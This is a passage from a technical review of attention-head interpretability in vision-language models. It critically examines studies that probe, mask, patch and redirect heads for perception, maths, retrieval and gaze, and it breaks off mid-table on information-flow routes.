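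These functions are related to subject matter. Colour and size come under low-level reception, while objects and the relationships between them come under high-level reception. Maths questions are usually about numbers. Heads that differ between functions could therefore be responding to content.

### How a head gets its function

The researchers tested two sizes each of InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma. Each model answers a subquestion with the main question and the earlier steps in its prompt. A separate language model then picks up to five of the most informative tokens in the answer, such as "fire" and "hydrant", and the researchers average each head's output over those tokens. To this vector they attach the average over all M heads in the same layer:

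$$x'_{l,m} = \left[\,\bar x_{l,m}\,;\ \bar x_l\,\right], \qquad \bar x_l = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bar x_{l,m}$$

A separate linear probe for each head and function then learns to tell that function from the rest. For maths, the probe receives the vectors from correctly answered maths questions and an equal number from correctly answered questions of other kinds, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe's accuracy is the head's score for that function.

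A high score shows that the head's output differs between maths answers and other answers, but not why. Maths answers tend to contain numerals, and decision-making answers often contain an option letter, so a head that responds to numerals could score well without helping to calculate anything. The steps also come in a typical order, with perception early and decisions last, so the length of the prompt partly predicts the label. Jiang and colleagues found that the wording and length of the subquestions overlap widely across functions, but a classifier can still use differences between overlapping distributions. A useful baseline would be a classifier that receives only the words of the question and answer. If it also reached 90 per cent, a head's 90 per cent would reveal little about calculation.

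Even without these confounds, a probe shows only that the information is present in a head's output. Heads copy and rewrite much of what earlier layers produce, so a head's output may distinguish maths from other tasks without any later component using it. Conversely, a general-purpose head that does the same job for all eight functions could be indispensable and still score near 50 per cent, because its output doesn't differ systematically between them. Choosing heads by probe accuracy therefore favours those that look specialised.

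The layer average is also a problem because every head in a layer shares it. If the average alone let a probe recognise maths 88 per cent of the time, every head in that layer could score about 88 per cent, including a head whose own output never changes. Comparing two heads in the same layer still gives some information about the heads, but comparing heads in different layers largely compares the layers. The highest-scoring tenth of the heads could even consist mostly of entire layers.

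### Few heads above the line

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7 per cent of heads exceed 90 per cent probe accuracy across the eight functions. The share is about 2 per cent each for maths and high-level vision, and below 1 per cent for every other function. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies on small, specialised sets of heads. But any strict enough threshold leaves few heads, and a head with 85 per cent probe accuracy may still be used.

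Chance also affects which heads pass. The test set has 92 questions on low-level vision, so a test that pairs them with an equal number of other questions has at most 184 examples. A probe with a true accuracy of 87 per cent would score above 90 per cent on a test of that size about 12 per cent of the time.

The researchers also report that 18 per cent of the functional heads in this model serve more than one function. Whether that is more overlap than chance would produce depends on how they chose the heads for each list. If each of the eight lists contains a tenth of the model's heads, random selection would put about 33 per cent of the listed heads on more than one list, so 18 per cent would indicate more separation than chance. If the lists contain only heads above 90 per cent accuracy, they are much shorter and random selection would give about 3 per cent, so 18 per cent would be a substantial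 overlap. The first case is more likely, because the researchers use the top tenth in their main experiments.

Jiang and colleagues' checks of the method are of mixed value. Three random seeds gave identical maps of head scores, which is expected because training a linear probe tends to give the same solution each time. Varying the number of answer tokens from one to five made little difference. Removing the main question or the earlier steps from the prompt changed the maps noticeably, so a head's apparent function depends partly on the context. They also found similar patterns in different models. Individual heads don't correspond across models, so the similarity must be in depth or in the overall spread of scores.

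### Masking the functional heads

To test whether the models use these heads, Jiang and colleagues multiply the outputs of the top tenth for a function by 0.001, which is almost the same as zero ablation. As a control, they do the same to an equal number of random heads. The table gives the percentage of satisfactory answers for four functions in the two Qwen models, averaged over five runs. A language model judged the answers for low-level vision. For the other functions, an answer counts as satisfactory if its wording or meaning is similar enough to a reference.

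| Function | 3B, random heads | 3B, function's heads | 7B, random heads | 7B, function's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision | 71.0 | 12.9 | 83.2 | 30.0 |
| High-level vision | 86.1 | 16.7 | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| Maths | 89.8 | 0.0 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Decision-making | 71.9 | 4.7 | 79.2 | 27.0 |

The low-level vision and decision-making heads clearly matter in both models. The maths heads seem essential in the 3B model, but in the 7B model removing them does no more damage than removing random heads. Jiang and colleagues describe the difference between functional and random heads as significant in nearly all cases, but 11 of their 48 p-values (one per function in each model) are above 0.05. Only the p-values for low-level vision and language knowledge recall are below 0.05 in all six models.

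These masks also include far more heads than the few counted in the sparsity result. At most about 2 per cent of the 7B model's heads exceed 90 per cent accuracy for any one function, so most heads in a 10 per cent mask score below 90 per cent.

In the 3B model, the result for maths depends on how the researchers build the probe's features. They tried different answer tokens, with and without the layer average:

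| Answer tokens | Layer average | Maths, random heads masked | Maths, maths heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 87.8 | 95.1 |
| First | Yes | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| Last | No | 82.9 | 95.1 |
| Last | Yes | 92.7 | 95.1 |
| First meaningful | No | 65.9 | 95.7 |
| First meaningful | Yes | 82.9 | 9.8 |
| Most informative | No | 92.7 | 85.4 |
| Most informative | Yes | 87.8 | 2.4 |

Removing the "maths heads" found by six of the eight recipes barely affects the model's maths performance. Performance collapses only when the researchers use meaningful tokens and also add the layer average. Adding the average may help the probe find the right heads, but it may also concentrate the selection in a few layers, and removing most of a layer's heads could do much more harm than removing the same number from across the network. Random masks that match the number of selected heads in each layer, as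 in Head Pursuit, would separate these explanations. The samples also seem small, since nearly all the percentages for maths are multiples of 1/41.

Jiang and colleagues also tried two kinds of activation patching, replacing the functional heads' outputs either with those from one random question about another function or with the average over all questions about that function. The next table compares both with masking in the 3B model, again using the language model's judgements.

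| Function | One other question | Average of another function | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision | 0.0 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| High-level vision | 20.5 | 17.4 | 16.7 |
| Visual recall | 62.1 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Language information | 35.8 | 35.2 | 63.0 |
| Language recall | 12.9 | 10.0 | 57.1 |
| Maths | 17.1 | 37.2 | 2.4 |
| Inference | 14.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Decision-making | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

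For maths, the replacement is the heads' average output on visual recall questions. This average contains no signal specific to the maths problem, yet it leaves 37 per cent of answers correct, compared with 2 per cent under masking. Much of the damage from masking must therefore come from losing output that the heads also produce for other functions. For language recall, replacement does more damage than masking, probably because a signal from the wrong task disrupts later layers more than a missing one does. These replacements have no random-head control, so they can't show that the chosen heads are unusually sensitive to them.

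### Removing one function and testing another

Jiang and colleagues also run a suitable test for selectivity, in which they mask the heads for one function and test a different one. For example, they remove the language recall heads and ask visual recall questions. They report that masking a function's own heads impairs that function significantly more than masking unrelated heads does.

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, sorted the heads of text-only models into eight functions, including retrieval (finding information in the prompt) and recall (producing it from memory). The table gives accuracy after masking.

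| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval questions | Recall questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

Qwen3-8B shows a clear double dissociation between retrieval and recall. Masking its retrieval heads halves retrieval accuracy without harming recall, while masking its recall heads harms recall and only slightly lowers retrieval accuracy. In Llama, masking the recall heads also mainly harms recall, but masking the retrieval heads harms recall at least as much. Llama's retrieval heads may be general-purpose heads that the model also uses to answer recall questions.

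In a related experiment on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Jiang and colleagues masked the heads for each of the five perception and recall functions in turn, then tested later steps that the intact model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 52–65 per cent on inference, 55–73 per cent on decision-making and 17–50 per cent on maths. The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy in which early functions support later ones. However, some of the loss occurs simply because the model's own answers feed into the later steps. If it misreads the table, it will calculate the wrong odds ratio even if its arithmetic is intact. The experiment also lacks a control in which random heads are masked.

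### Loss of one function or general breakdown?

When a model scores close to zero on maths after masking, it may have lost the ability to calculate, or it may have stopped producing sensible answers to anything. The scores don't show which, because a wrong sum and a meaningless string both count as failures.

In one published example, a model with its high-level vision heads masked is shown a picture of soup and a sandwich and reports that the only food is a sandwich. It still answers fluently, so it seems to have lost something specific. In another, a model correctly states what drivers must do at a stop sign, but when its heads for language information are masked, its entire answer is "Your answer here", which looks like a leftover from the instructions.

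Results from Qwen2.5-VL-3B provide some evidence that masking heads does not simply break the whole model. Masking its perception and recall heads left more than half of the inference and decision-making answers correct, while masking the inference or decision-making heads left at most 5 per cent of the corresponding answers correct. If the masks were the same size, removing a large set of high-scoring heads is not enough by itself to stop the model from answering. The inference and decision-making heads could still be ones that every task needs. To rule this out, a researcher would have to mask them and ask the model simple questions about colours or objects.

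It also helps to compare scores with guessing, as with Head Pursuit's digit tasks. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to find heads for spatial perception. Masking these heads reduced three models' accuracy on VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about positions, from 62–66 per cent to 18–24 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so unless the models systematically chose the wrong answer, many of their outputs must have been neither "true" nor "false". The study's comparison with random heads is also doubtful, because some of its figures for random masking are identical to those for the intact model. For spatial perception, both figures are 61.37 per cent in InternVL3-2B and 80.04 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

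Reading the failed answers helps too. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that masking retrieval heads in a text model often made its Swahili incoherent, a bigger problem than failing to find the information. Researchers could report how many of the masked model's answers are fluent and correctly formatted, and how well it still predicts ordinary text.

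A model that still writes fluently but fails at maths may have lost some other ability that the maths problems require. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) identified heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that find a specified item in long documents of text and images. Masking them lowered accuracy on four benchmarks of maths and other reasoning by an average of 24.3 points, or 38.8 points when the model wrote out its steps. In CogVision, the model must often retrieve numbers and formulas from earlier steps before it can calculate, so some of the "maths heads" may be retrieving these. This could be tested by giving the model the same sum with and without the need to look anything up.

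### Uneven results on other benchmarks

Functional heads should also matter outside the dataset used to identify them. Jiang and colleagues masked high-level vision heads on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs whose answers require outside knowledge, and maths heads on Clevr-Math, a set of arithmetic questions about pictures of simple shapes. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

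| Model | OK-VQA, intact | OK-VQA, vision heads masked | Clevr-Math, intact | Clevr-Math, maths heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54 | 7 | 94 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55 | 55 | 70 | 59 |
| InternVL3-2B | 46 | 44 | 20 | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51 | 53 | 93 | 13 |
| Gemma 2B | 21 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 4B | 20 | 21 | 14 | 13 |

Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B loses more than three points on OK-VQA, and only three of the six models lose more than one point on Clevr-Math, although the paper describes a significant drop across all models. InternVL3-2B improves by nine points on Clevr-Math without its maths heads. The Gemma models' scores on that benchmark start so low that they can't fall much.

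InternVL3-8B's drop from 93 to 13 per cent on Clevr-Math is the best evidence that its maths heads matter on new questions. Masking a tenth of its heads for high-level vision did no harm on OK-VQA, which strengthens the case. But Clevr-Math may be easier to disrupt, and the researchers didn't test masking the vision heads on Clevr-Math or random heads on either benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses only 11 points on Clevr-Math, in line with the small effect of masking its maths heads on CogVision. Other heads could be doing the same work, or the probe may have picked heads that play little part in maths.

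Strengthening functional heads gives small and uneven improvements. Jiang and colleagues strengthen them by shifting each head's output in the direction that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers for its function. For visual recall in InternVL3-8B, accuracy rises from 88.5 to 91.7 per cent, or three more correct answers out of 96. On the three outside benchmarks, no model gains more than three points.

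### Perception in early layers, reasoning in later ones

A coarser division has only two groups. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, sort heads into perception heads in shallow layers and reasoning heads in deeper ones. With S for the share of a head's attention that goes to the image and ℓ for its layer, the rules are

$$\text{perception: } \ell \le \ell_{\text{perc}} \text{ and } S \ge \tau_{\text{perc}}, \qquad \text{reasoning: } \ell \ge \ell_{\text{reas}} \text{ and } S \le \tau_{\text{reas}}$$

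The study defines perception heads partly by their depth, so their shallowness is not a discovery. The definition also depends on attention to the image, which Kim and colleagues found to be unrelated to a head's importance for naming objects.

Lu and colleagues chose the layer boundaries by trying more than 150 combinations and measuring benchmark accuracy. They settled on layers up to 7 for perception and from 3 onward for reasoning, so both kinds of head can occur in layers 3 to 7. The best starting layer for reasoning was between 2 and 5 on a mainly visual benchmark and around 10 on a maths benchmark. They describe the boundaries as task-dependent bands. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) likewise argues that heads in one layer can have quite different functions, and it identifies visual heads from attention statistics alone.

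Amplifying both groups raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across three reasoning models and five benchmarks, although the researchers had used some of the same benchmarks to choose the settings. Amplifying one group at a time shows more about what each group does. In Kimi-VL, amplifying perception heads alone raised accuracy on the maths benchmark MathVista from 63.5 to 69.2 per cent, and amplifying reasoning heads alone raised it to 69.4. In Ocean-R1, the effects were the opposite of what the labels imply. Amplifying reasoning heads raised accuracy on HallusionBench, a visual test, from 49.4 to 54.4 per cent, while amplifying perception heads lowered it to 48.2. On MathVision, another maths benchmark, perception heads helped slightly more than reasoning heads. Many other comparisons fit the labels better, but these cases suggest that the labels describe where heads attend more reliably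 than what they do.

### Can function or depth explain category differences?

Function could plausibly explain some of V-SEAM's results, since its object, attribute and relation questions also require different operations. *Attention in Space* treats spatial perception and relational reasoning as cognitive functions, though V-SEAM would put questions that test them in a semantic category. Heads can also specialize by operation within a single task. *Counting Circuits* (2026) distinguishes between heads that collect object information from the image and heads that write the total.

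Layer depth could produce similar differences, since V-SEAM located image-text matching in earlier layers for objects than for attributes and relations. Depth explains the lists of individual heads less well. In LLaVA, the ten colour heads span layers 0 to 26 and the ten material heads span layers 3 to 22, yet the two lists share only three heads.

Researchers would need to vary function and subject matter independently to tell which one divides the heads. They could ask a model to identify, compare and count colours, then do the same with animals. The division would be by function if counting colours and counting animals produced matching lists of heads, or by subject if counting colours and comparing colours did. CogVision can't provide this comparison, because its maths questions differ from its colour questions in both function and subject.

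Cognitive function is a poor explanation for the category differences in Head Pursuit's classification tasks and in Kim and colleagues' object naming. The models performed nearly the same operation for every category, so the differences must come from something else, such as the content of the pictures or the words of the answers.

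## Heads that serve every category

To answer a question about colours, animals or positions, a model has to find the relevant part of the picture. Several studies report that a small set of heads does this whatever the question is about. If so, a model could depend heavily on a few dozen heads without using different ones for different kinds of meaning.

### Why a short list of heads isn't enough

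If removing ten specific heads badly harms answers about colour and removing ten random heads doesn't, the computation for colour is concentrated in a few heads (researchers call this sparsity). But the same ten heads may matter just as much for questions about position, as with V-SEAM's ablations.

One head can serve many categories because its attention weights come from a match between two vectors. The position that reads has a query, which sets what the head looks for, and each position it could read from has a key:

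$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here d is the length of these vectors. The query changes with the question, while the head stays the same.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each picture was a strip of panels with a letter inside a shape in each panel, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" They found 16 "binding heads" that match the requested shape to its panel. They then copied queries or keys from a run with a different picture and question. When they copied the queries of eight heads, the model gave the letter inside the shape named in the other question in 81.0 per cent of cases. The model matched the shape in its own question to the other picture's layout in 83.1 per cent of cases when they copied the keys of eight heads. Most of these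 heads were binding heads.

In a direct comparison, the same binding heads did the matching whether the researchers identified the panel by colour or by shape. But the pictures were simple drawings, and colour and shape are both visible properties of a single figure, so a relation such as "left of" might need other heads.

### CoRe heads

The most detailed case for shared heads in realistic material comes from Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*. "CoRe" stands for context-aware retrieval. The researchers used four datasets in which people had marked the part of the input that a question or description refers to: an object in a photograph (RefCOCOg), an object in certain frames of a video (VidSTG), and the relevant pages or figures in long documents (MMLongBench and MMDocIR). A head's score is the share of attention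 that the words of the question give to the marked part:

$$\text{RAM}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in V^*} A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

RAM stands for retrieval attention mass, q is the set of positions holding the question, and V* is the set of positions holding the marked part. The highest-scoring heads are the CoRe heads.

Sun and colleagues contrast these heads with "vision heads", which they choose by attention to the whole image. They argue that a high RAM score shows targeted retrieval because the score counts only attention to the relevant region, but how well this holds depends on the region's size. Suppose one head spreads 80 per cent of its attention evenly across the image, while another puts 15 per cent on the target and none on the rest of the image. If the target fills a quarter of the image, the first head scores 0.20 and the second 0.15, so the unselective head ranks higher.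 If the target is one page out of twenty, the scores are 0.04 and 0.15. The measure therefore separates the two kinds of head much better in long documents than in photographs of large objects.

In maps of one model's heads, the CoRe heads are few and localised, while the vision heads cover much of the middle and later layers. The number and spread of CoRe heads vary between models. High scores are concentrated in roughly layers 44 to 56 in Qwen3-VL-32B, but occur through nearly the whole network in InternVL3.5-8B.

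To test whether the models need these heads, Sun and colleagues disabled between 5 and 30 of them and measured accuracy on MMLongBench. Disabling the five highest-scoring heads lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from about 45.3 to 27.0 per cent and LLaVA-OneVision's from 16.4 to 10.6. With 30 disabled, both models scored below 7 per cent. Disabling the lowest-scoring heads did little harm, less than disabling random ones. Sun and colleagues refer in their abstract to the top 5 per cent of CoRe heads, but 30 heads are only about 2.6 per cent of the 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-4B.

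The drop is much larger than in V-SEAM, where removing ten heads usually lowered LLaVA's score by a few points. The task probably explains part of the difference, since a model depends more on search when it has to find one page among many than when it looks at a single photograph. But the scores don't show whether a model without its 30 top heads could still answer a question that requires no search. In this experiment, Sun and colleagues compared the CoRe heads only with low-scoring and random heads. They didn't disable the vision heads as a set, so the claim that the two groups have different functions is based on where the heads are and what they attend to.

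### The same heads for photographs, videos and documents

Sun and colleagues compared how the heads in Qwen3-VL-4B ranked on each of the four datasets. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures are weaker evidence of shared top heads than they seem, because the calculation includes every head. Heads that attend almost entirely to text will rank low on any dataset with pictures, which raises the correlation even if the top heads differ.

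The overlap among the top-ranked heads is better evidence. About 30 heads were in the top 5 per cent on all four datasets, which is roughly half of each list of about 58. Four random lists of that length would almost never share even one head. Sun and colleagues say that only a marginal fraction of heads vary with the dataset. That understates the variation, because roughly half of each list is not shared by all four datasets, although some of those heads may have just missed the cut-off on one dataset.

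None of this compares semantic categories. A photograph and a scanned page differ in format, and the descriptions in RefCOCOg mix objects, attributes and spatial relations. Sun and colleagues show that the heads are general across kinds of input, but they assume without testing that this extends to kinds of meaning. They could have tested it by scoring the heads separately on descriptions that rely on colour and descriptions that rely on position.

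Another experiment, meant to make models faster, comes closer to comparing types of question. While the model reads a long video, only the top CoRe heads can attend to all of it. Every other head can attend only to a sliding window of nearby positions. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on six types of question from the MLVU benchmark.

| Heads with a full view | Topic | Small detail | First-person video | Plot | Order of actions | Count of actions | Average |
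|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.5 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 37.4 | 65.8 |
| 8.7% | 90.1 | 73.8 | 58.2 | 74.0 | 61.8 | 35.4 | 65.6 |
| 1.7% | 89.0 | 68.7 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 34.0 | 62.8 |

When about 100 heads keep the full view, the average barely changes. When only about 20 do, the model loses 7.3 points on plot questions and 5.4 on small details, but gains 2.3 on first-person video. The same 20 heads evidently don't serve all six types equally well. Plot questions may need extra heads of their own or more information from distant frames. The table also doesn't include a version where 20 random heads keep the full view, which would show how much the choice of heads matters.

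Even the best CoRe heads attend to much besides the target. Sun and colleagues took the 5 per cent of tokens that each head attended to most and measured the share that fell in the marked region. For the top 15 heads, it was 25.6 per cent in Qwen3-VL-4B and 14.4 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision, against about 2 per cent for the bottom 15. The top heads are clearly more selective, but calling them precise extractors goes too far.

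### Heads that find a described object

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, tried to locate objects using attention alone. They gave the model a picture and a description such as "third from right", and recorded where each head attended from the last word. They kept the heads that gave the image enough attention, then counted how often, over 1,000 examples, each head's attention was among the ten most compact. They called the three heads with the highest counts the model's "localization heads". Adding these heads' attention maps gives a region, and the smallest rectangle around it is the predicted location.

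The method worked in all ten models tested, which had between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it found the right object in 86.5 per cent of cases on the RefCOCO validation set, compared with 65.0 per cent for the best earlier method that needed no training and 87.0 per cent for Shikra-7B, a model trained to locate objects. On a related task, outlining the object, the average score over the ten models rose from 64.5 with one head to 67.1 with three, then fell to 58.9 with five.

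RefCOCO's two test sets allow a rough comparison between categories, although Kang and colleagues don't set out to make one. One set has pictures with several people, and the other has pictures with several objects of another kind. The same three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B score 89.8 per cent on people and 80.2 per cent on other objects. These heads therefore aren't specific to either category, although the sets may differ in difficulty.

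A weakness of this study is that it measures attention without intervening on it. When LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked to state the location of an object in RefCOCOg, a similar benchmark, it is right only 2.9 per cent of the time, while its three heads point to the right place in 82.3 per cent of cases. Kang and colleagues suggest that the heads may support normal text generation only indirectly. The top two heads they identify in this model, L14H24 and L14H13, are also not among the most important heads that Kim and colleagues list for the dog, the boat and the doughnut. This fits the earlier finding that attention is a poor guide to importance.

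Bi and colleagues also used attention to look for "visual heads" in nine LLaVA-type models. They asked the models to count things, so every answer was a digit from 1 to 7, and measured how much each head attended to the image from the answer's position. High-attention heads clustered in particular layers, mostly early and middle ones. The visual heads were similar in models built on the same language model family but differed between families.

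Bi and colleagues asked a counting question in three forms: "How many objects are there?", "How many people are in the picture?" and "How many beings are there?" Naming a specific kind of object made a few more heads attend to the image, such as head 12 in layer 30, while the broad term "beings" had little effect. All three questions ask for a count, so the comparison only varies how specific they are, but it does show that the set of heads attending to the image isn't completely fixed. The pattern also changed on other benchmarks, including POPE, until the researchers accounted for how concentrated each head's attention was as well as its total.

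In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of content more deliberately. They applied activation patching to LLaVA and to BLIP, an older model in which dedicated cross-attention heads carry image information to the text. They used pairs of pictures that differ in one meaningful respect, on three tasks. One task involved people, actions and objects, another involved the states of objects, and the third involved facial expressions. In both models, some heads mattered across the tasks. The researchers describe these heads in BLIP as detecting objects, suppressing objects or suppressing outliers. In LLaVA, they found only outlier suppression among these heads.

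This is stronger evidence for shared heads than similar attention would be, because in patching each head had to transmit the difference between the two pictures. Other heads could still matter for only one task, as V-SEAM's lists also suggest.

### Redirecting the model's gaze

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, went from observing attention to controlling it. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is its average attention to the panel in question:

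$$\text{gaze}_h = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^{(h)}_{k,k}$$

The first index is the panel the question is about, and the second is the panel that receives the attention. A head that always attends to the same panel therefore scores low, even if it attends only to the image. The researchers kept the score as a raw amount because dividing it by the head's total attention to the image would let in heads that hardly attend to the image.

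They then asked the model what happens in the strip as a whole while forcing the top 100 heads to attend to a single panel. A language model judged which panel the answer described best. It chose the target panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. Forcing every head to attend to the target produced nonsense. The table compares the gaze heads with random heads from similar layers and with heads chosen by two older criteria: the amount of attention to the image ("image heads") and Kang and colleagues' criterion.

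| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

The ten best image heads do no better than random heads, so attending heavily to the image is different from controlling what the model describes. The three criteria also select different heads, since their top tens share at most one head and only 13 heads are in all three top hundreds. Studies that report finding the heads for looking at pictures may therefore be describing largely different sets.

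The same gaze heads worked on photographs. Gandikota and Bau directed them to one object in a COCO picture and asked what the main object was. The model named the target in 76.5 per cent of 23,452 cases, compared with 25.9 per cent for random heads. COCO has 80 object categories, but the published results are broken down only by object size, so we can't tell whether the heads work as well for food as for animals. The high average makes it unlikely that the heads fail on most categories, but there could still be large differences between them.

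The method worked less well in LLaVA models, which provided much of the evidence for differences between categories. Redirection reached at most 39.0 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where random heads reached 26.7 per cent. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may need an image encoder trained together with the language model. They count both LLaVA families as having frozen encoders, but Bi and colleagues list LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) as trained in full. Resolution may also explain the weaker results, because Gandikota and Bau had to squeeze each strip into a square, which left LLaVA-1.5 only four columns of patches per panel. Whatever the reason, LLaVA may not have a shared set of heads as powerful as the one that controls descriptions in Qwen3-VL.

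### The same place, different content

These studies count against two of the views described at the start of this report. Redirecting 100 gaze heads has a much larger effect than redirecting 100 random ones, which suggests that the search for the relevant region isn't spread evenly over the network. Gandikota and colleagues also found the same binding heads at work for colours and shapes, which is evidence against each category having its own heads from the moment the model starts processing the image.

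These results leave room for heads to specialise in what they pass on. Two heads can attend to the same shirt while one transmits its colour and the other its shape. RAM, the gaze score and Kang and colleagues' criterion use only attention weights, so they would treat these heads as equivalent. Redirecting 100 heads together doesn't distinguish them either. If the 100 included separate groups for colour, text and mood, redirecting them all to one panel would still change the answer to any question about that panel.

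There are signs of such a division. Gandikota and colleagues searched for gaze heads again, this time by copying each head's queries and checking whether the model read a letter from a different panel. Of the 32 heads they selected, 23 were among the 100 from the earlier study. Copying the queries of the 32 redirected the answer in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.2 per cent for the earlier 100. They attribute the smaller number of heads to the task, since reading a letter requires less varied information than describing a comic. When they repeated the search for heads that retrieve a shape or a drawn object, they found partly different sets. They also credit *Gaze Heads* with showing that individual heads specialise in content such as colour or mood, but the June 2026 version of that paper contains no such test.

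As V-SEAM's lists showed, partly different lists of heads are weak evidence that a model uses separate heads for each category. To establish a division, a researcher could block the letter heads from the image and ask the model about shapes, then block the shape heads and ask about letters. Other routes for the same information would complicate this test. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked all 32 letter heads from the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2 per cent of cases, because earlier positions in the prompt had also picked up the letter. Accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent only when they blocked those positions as well.

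Specialised heads could also act after the shared ones. Qwen3-VL-8B has an arrangement like this for the language of its answers. When the model is asked in English, German, French or Chinese to name a coloured shape, it uses gaze heads whose output is nearly the same in every language. Copying that output from another run changed the named shape in 82.0 per cent of cases and never changed the language. A different set of 16 heads determined the language, and copying their output changed it in 95.3 per cent of cases without changing the shape. These heads are divided by function, but a model could divide categories of meaning in the same way, with shared heads that find a shirt and later heads that pick out its colour.

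Inverting Head Pursuit's digit heads hardly affected results on satellite pictures. Explaining this seems to require a selective step, either in what heads fetch or in what happens afterwards.

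## Tracing routes through the model: visual lookup and counting

A list of important heads, such as the ten that Wang and colleagues give for colour, doesn't show how information moves through the model. To trace a route, a researcher has to identify what one component passes to another and then alter or cut only that link.

Gandikota and colleagues traced a route through Qwen3-VL-8B using their strips of lettered shapes. The binding heads do their matching at the word in the question that names the shape. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 16 heads with outputs from another run, the model's answer changed to match the copied outputs in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for random heads. Another 16 heads, the "relay heads", act at a later position and read the result from the question. When the researchers blocked the relay heads from attending to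 the text, the model gave the right letter in 7.8 per cent of cases, compared with 99.8 per cent when they blocked random heads.

Two further tests examined the link between the binding heads and the relay heads. In an otherwise unedited run, the researchers gave the relay heads the shape word's values from a run with copied binding outputs, and the answer changed in 89.0 per cent of cases. They then kept the copied outputs but gave the relay heads the original values, and the model returned to its original answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. Nearly all of the binding heads' effect therefore passes through the relay heads. The binding heads seem to pass on the panel's location, because giving them the other picture's image content left the answer unchanged in 95.4 per cent of cases.

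### Two routes from the image to the answer

Most studies trace routes between groups of positions instead of between heads. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) uses attention knockout, which sets the attention weights from one group of positions to another to zero. If this makes the answer much less probable, information needed for the answer must normally pass between the two groups.

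Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, point out that earlier knockout studies disagreed. One found that the last token reads an object's identity directly from the image, and another found that visual information always passes through the question first. In what Salazar and colleagues call the direct route, the information stays at the image positions until the last token reads it in the later layers. In the text-mediated route, it moves to the words of the question in the middle layers, and the last token reads it from there.

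They compared three tasks: recognition, in which the model names an object; localisation, in which it says where an object is in the picture; and relations, in which it says where one object is relative to another. For each task, they made 400 drawings of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid, with one shape per drawing for recognition and localisation and two for relations. They also used natural images, mostly photographs, with 146 examples for recognition, 3,407 for localisation and 1,846 for relations. Most results are for Qwen3-VL-4B, with checks on larger Qwen3-VL models, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

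Their main method is activation patching with two pictures and one question. The model must answer correctly for both pictures, and the answers must differ. The researchers copy the states at the image positions, at the question's words or at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. The score is

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{first}}}{P_{\text{second}} - P_{\text{first}}}$$

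where each P is the probability of the second picture's answer. A score of 1 means that the copied states were enough to change the answer completely.

They also copied the question's states in every layer at once, so that the question's words carried information about one picture and the image positions carried information about the other. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer then matched the picture carried by the question's words. The last three columns come from a separate test and show how many points its accuracy changed when the researchers blocked attention along one link in all layers.

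| Images | Task | Followed the question's words (%) | Image to last token blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Recognition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drawings | Localisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drawings | Relations | 98.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
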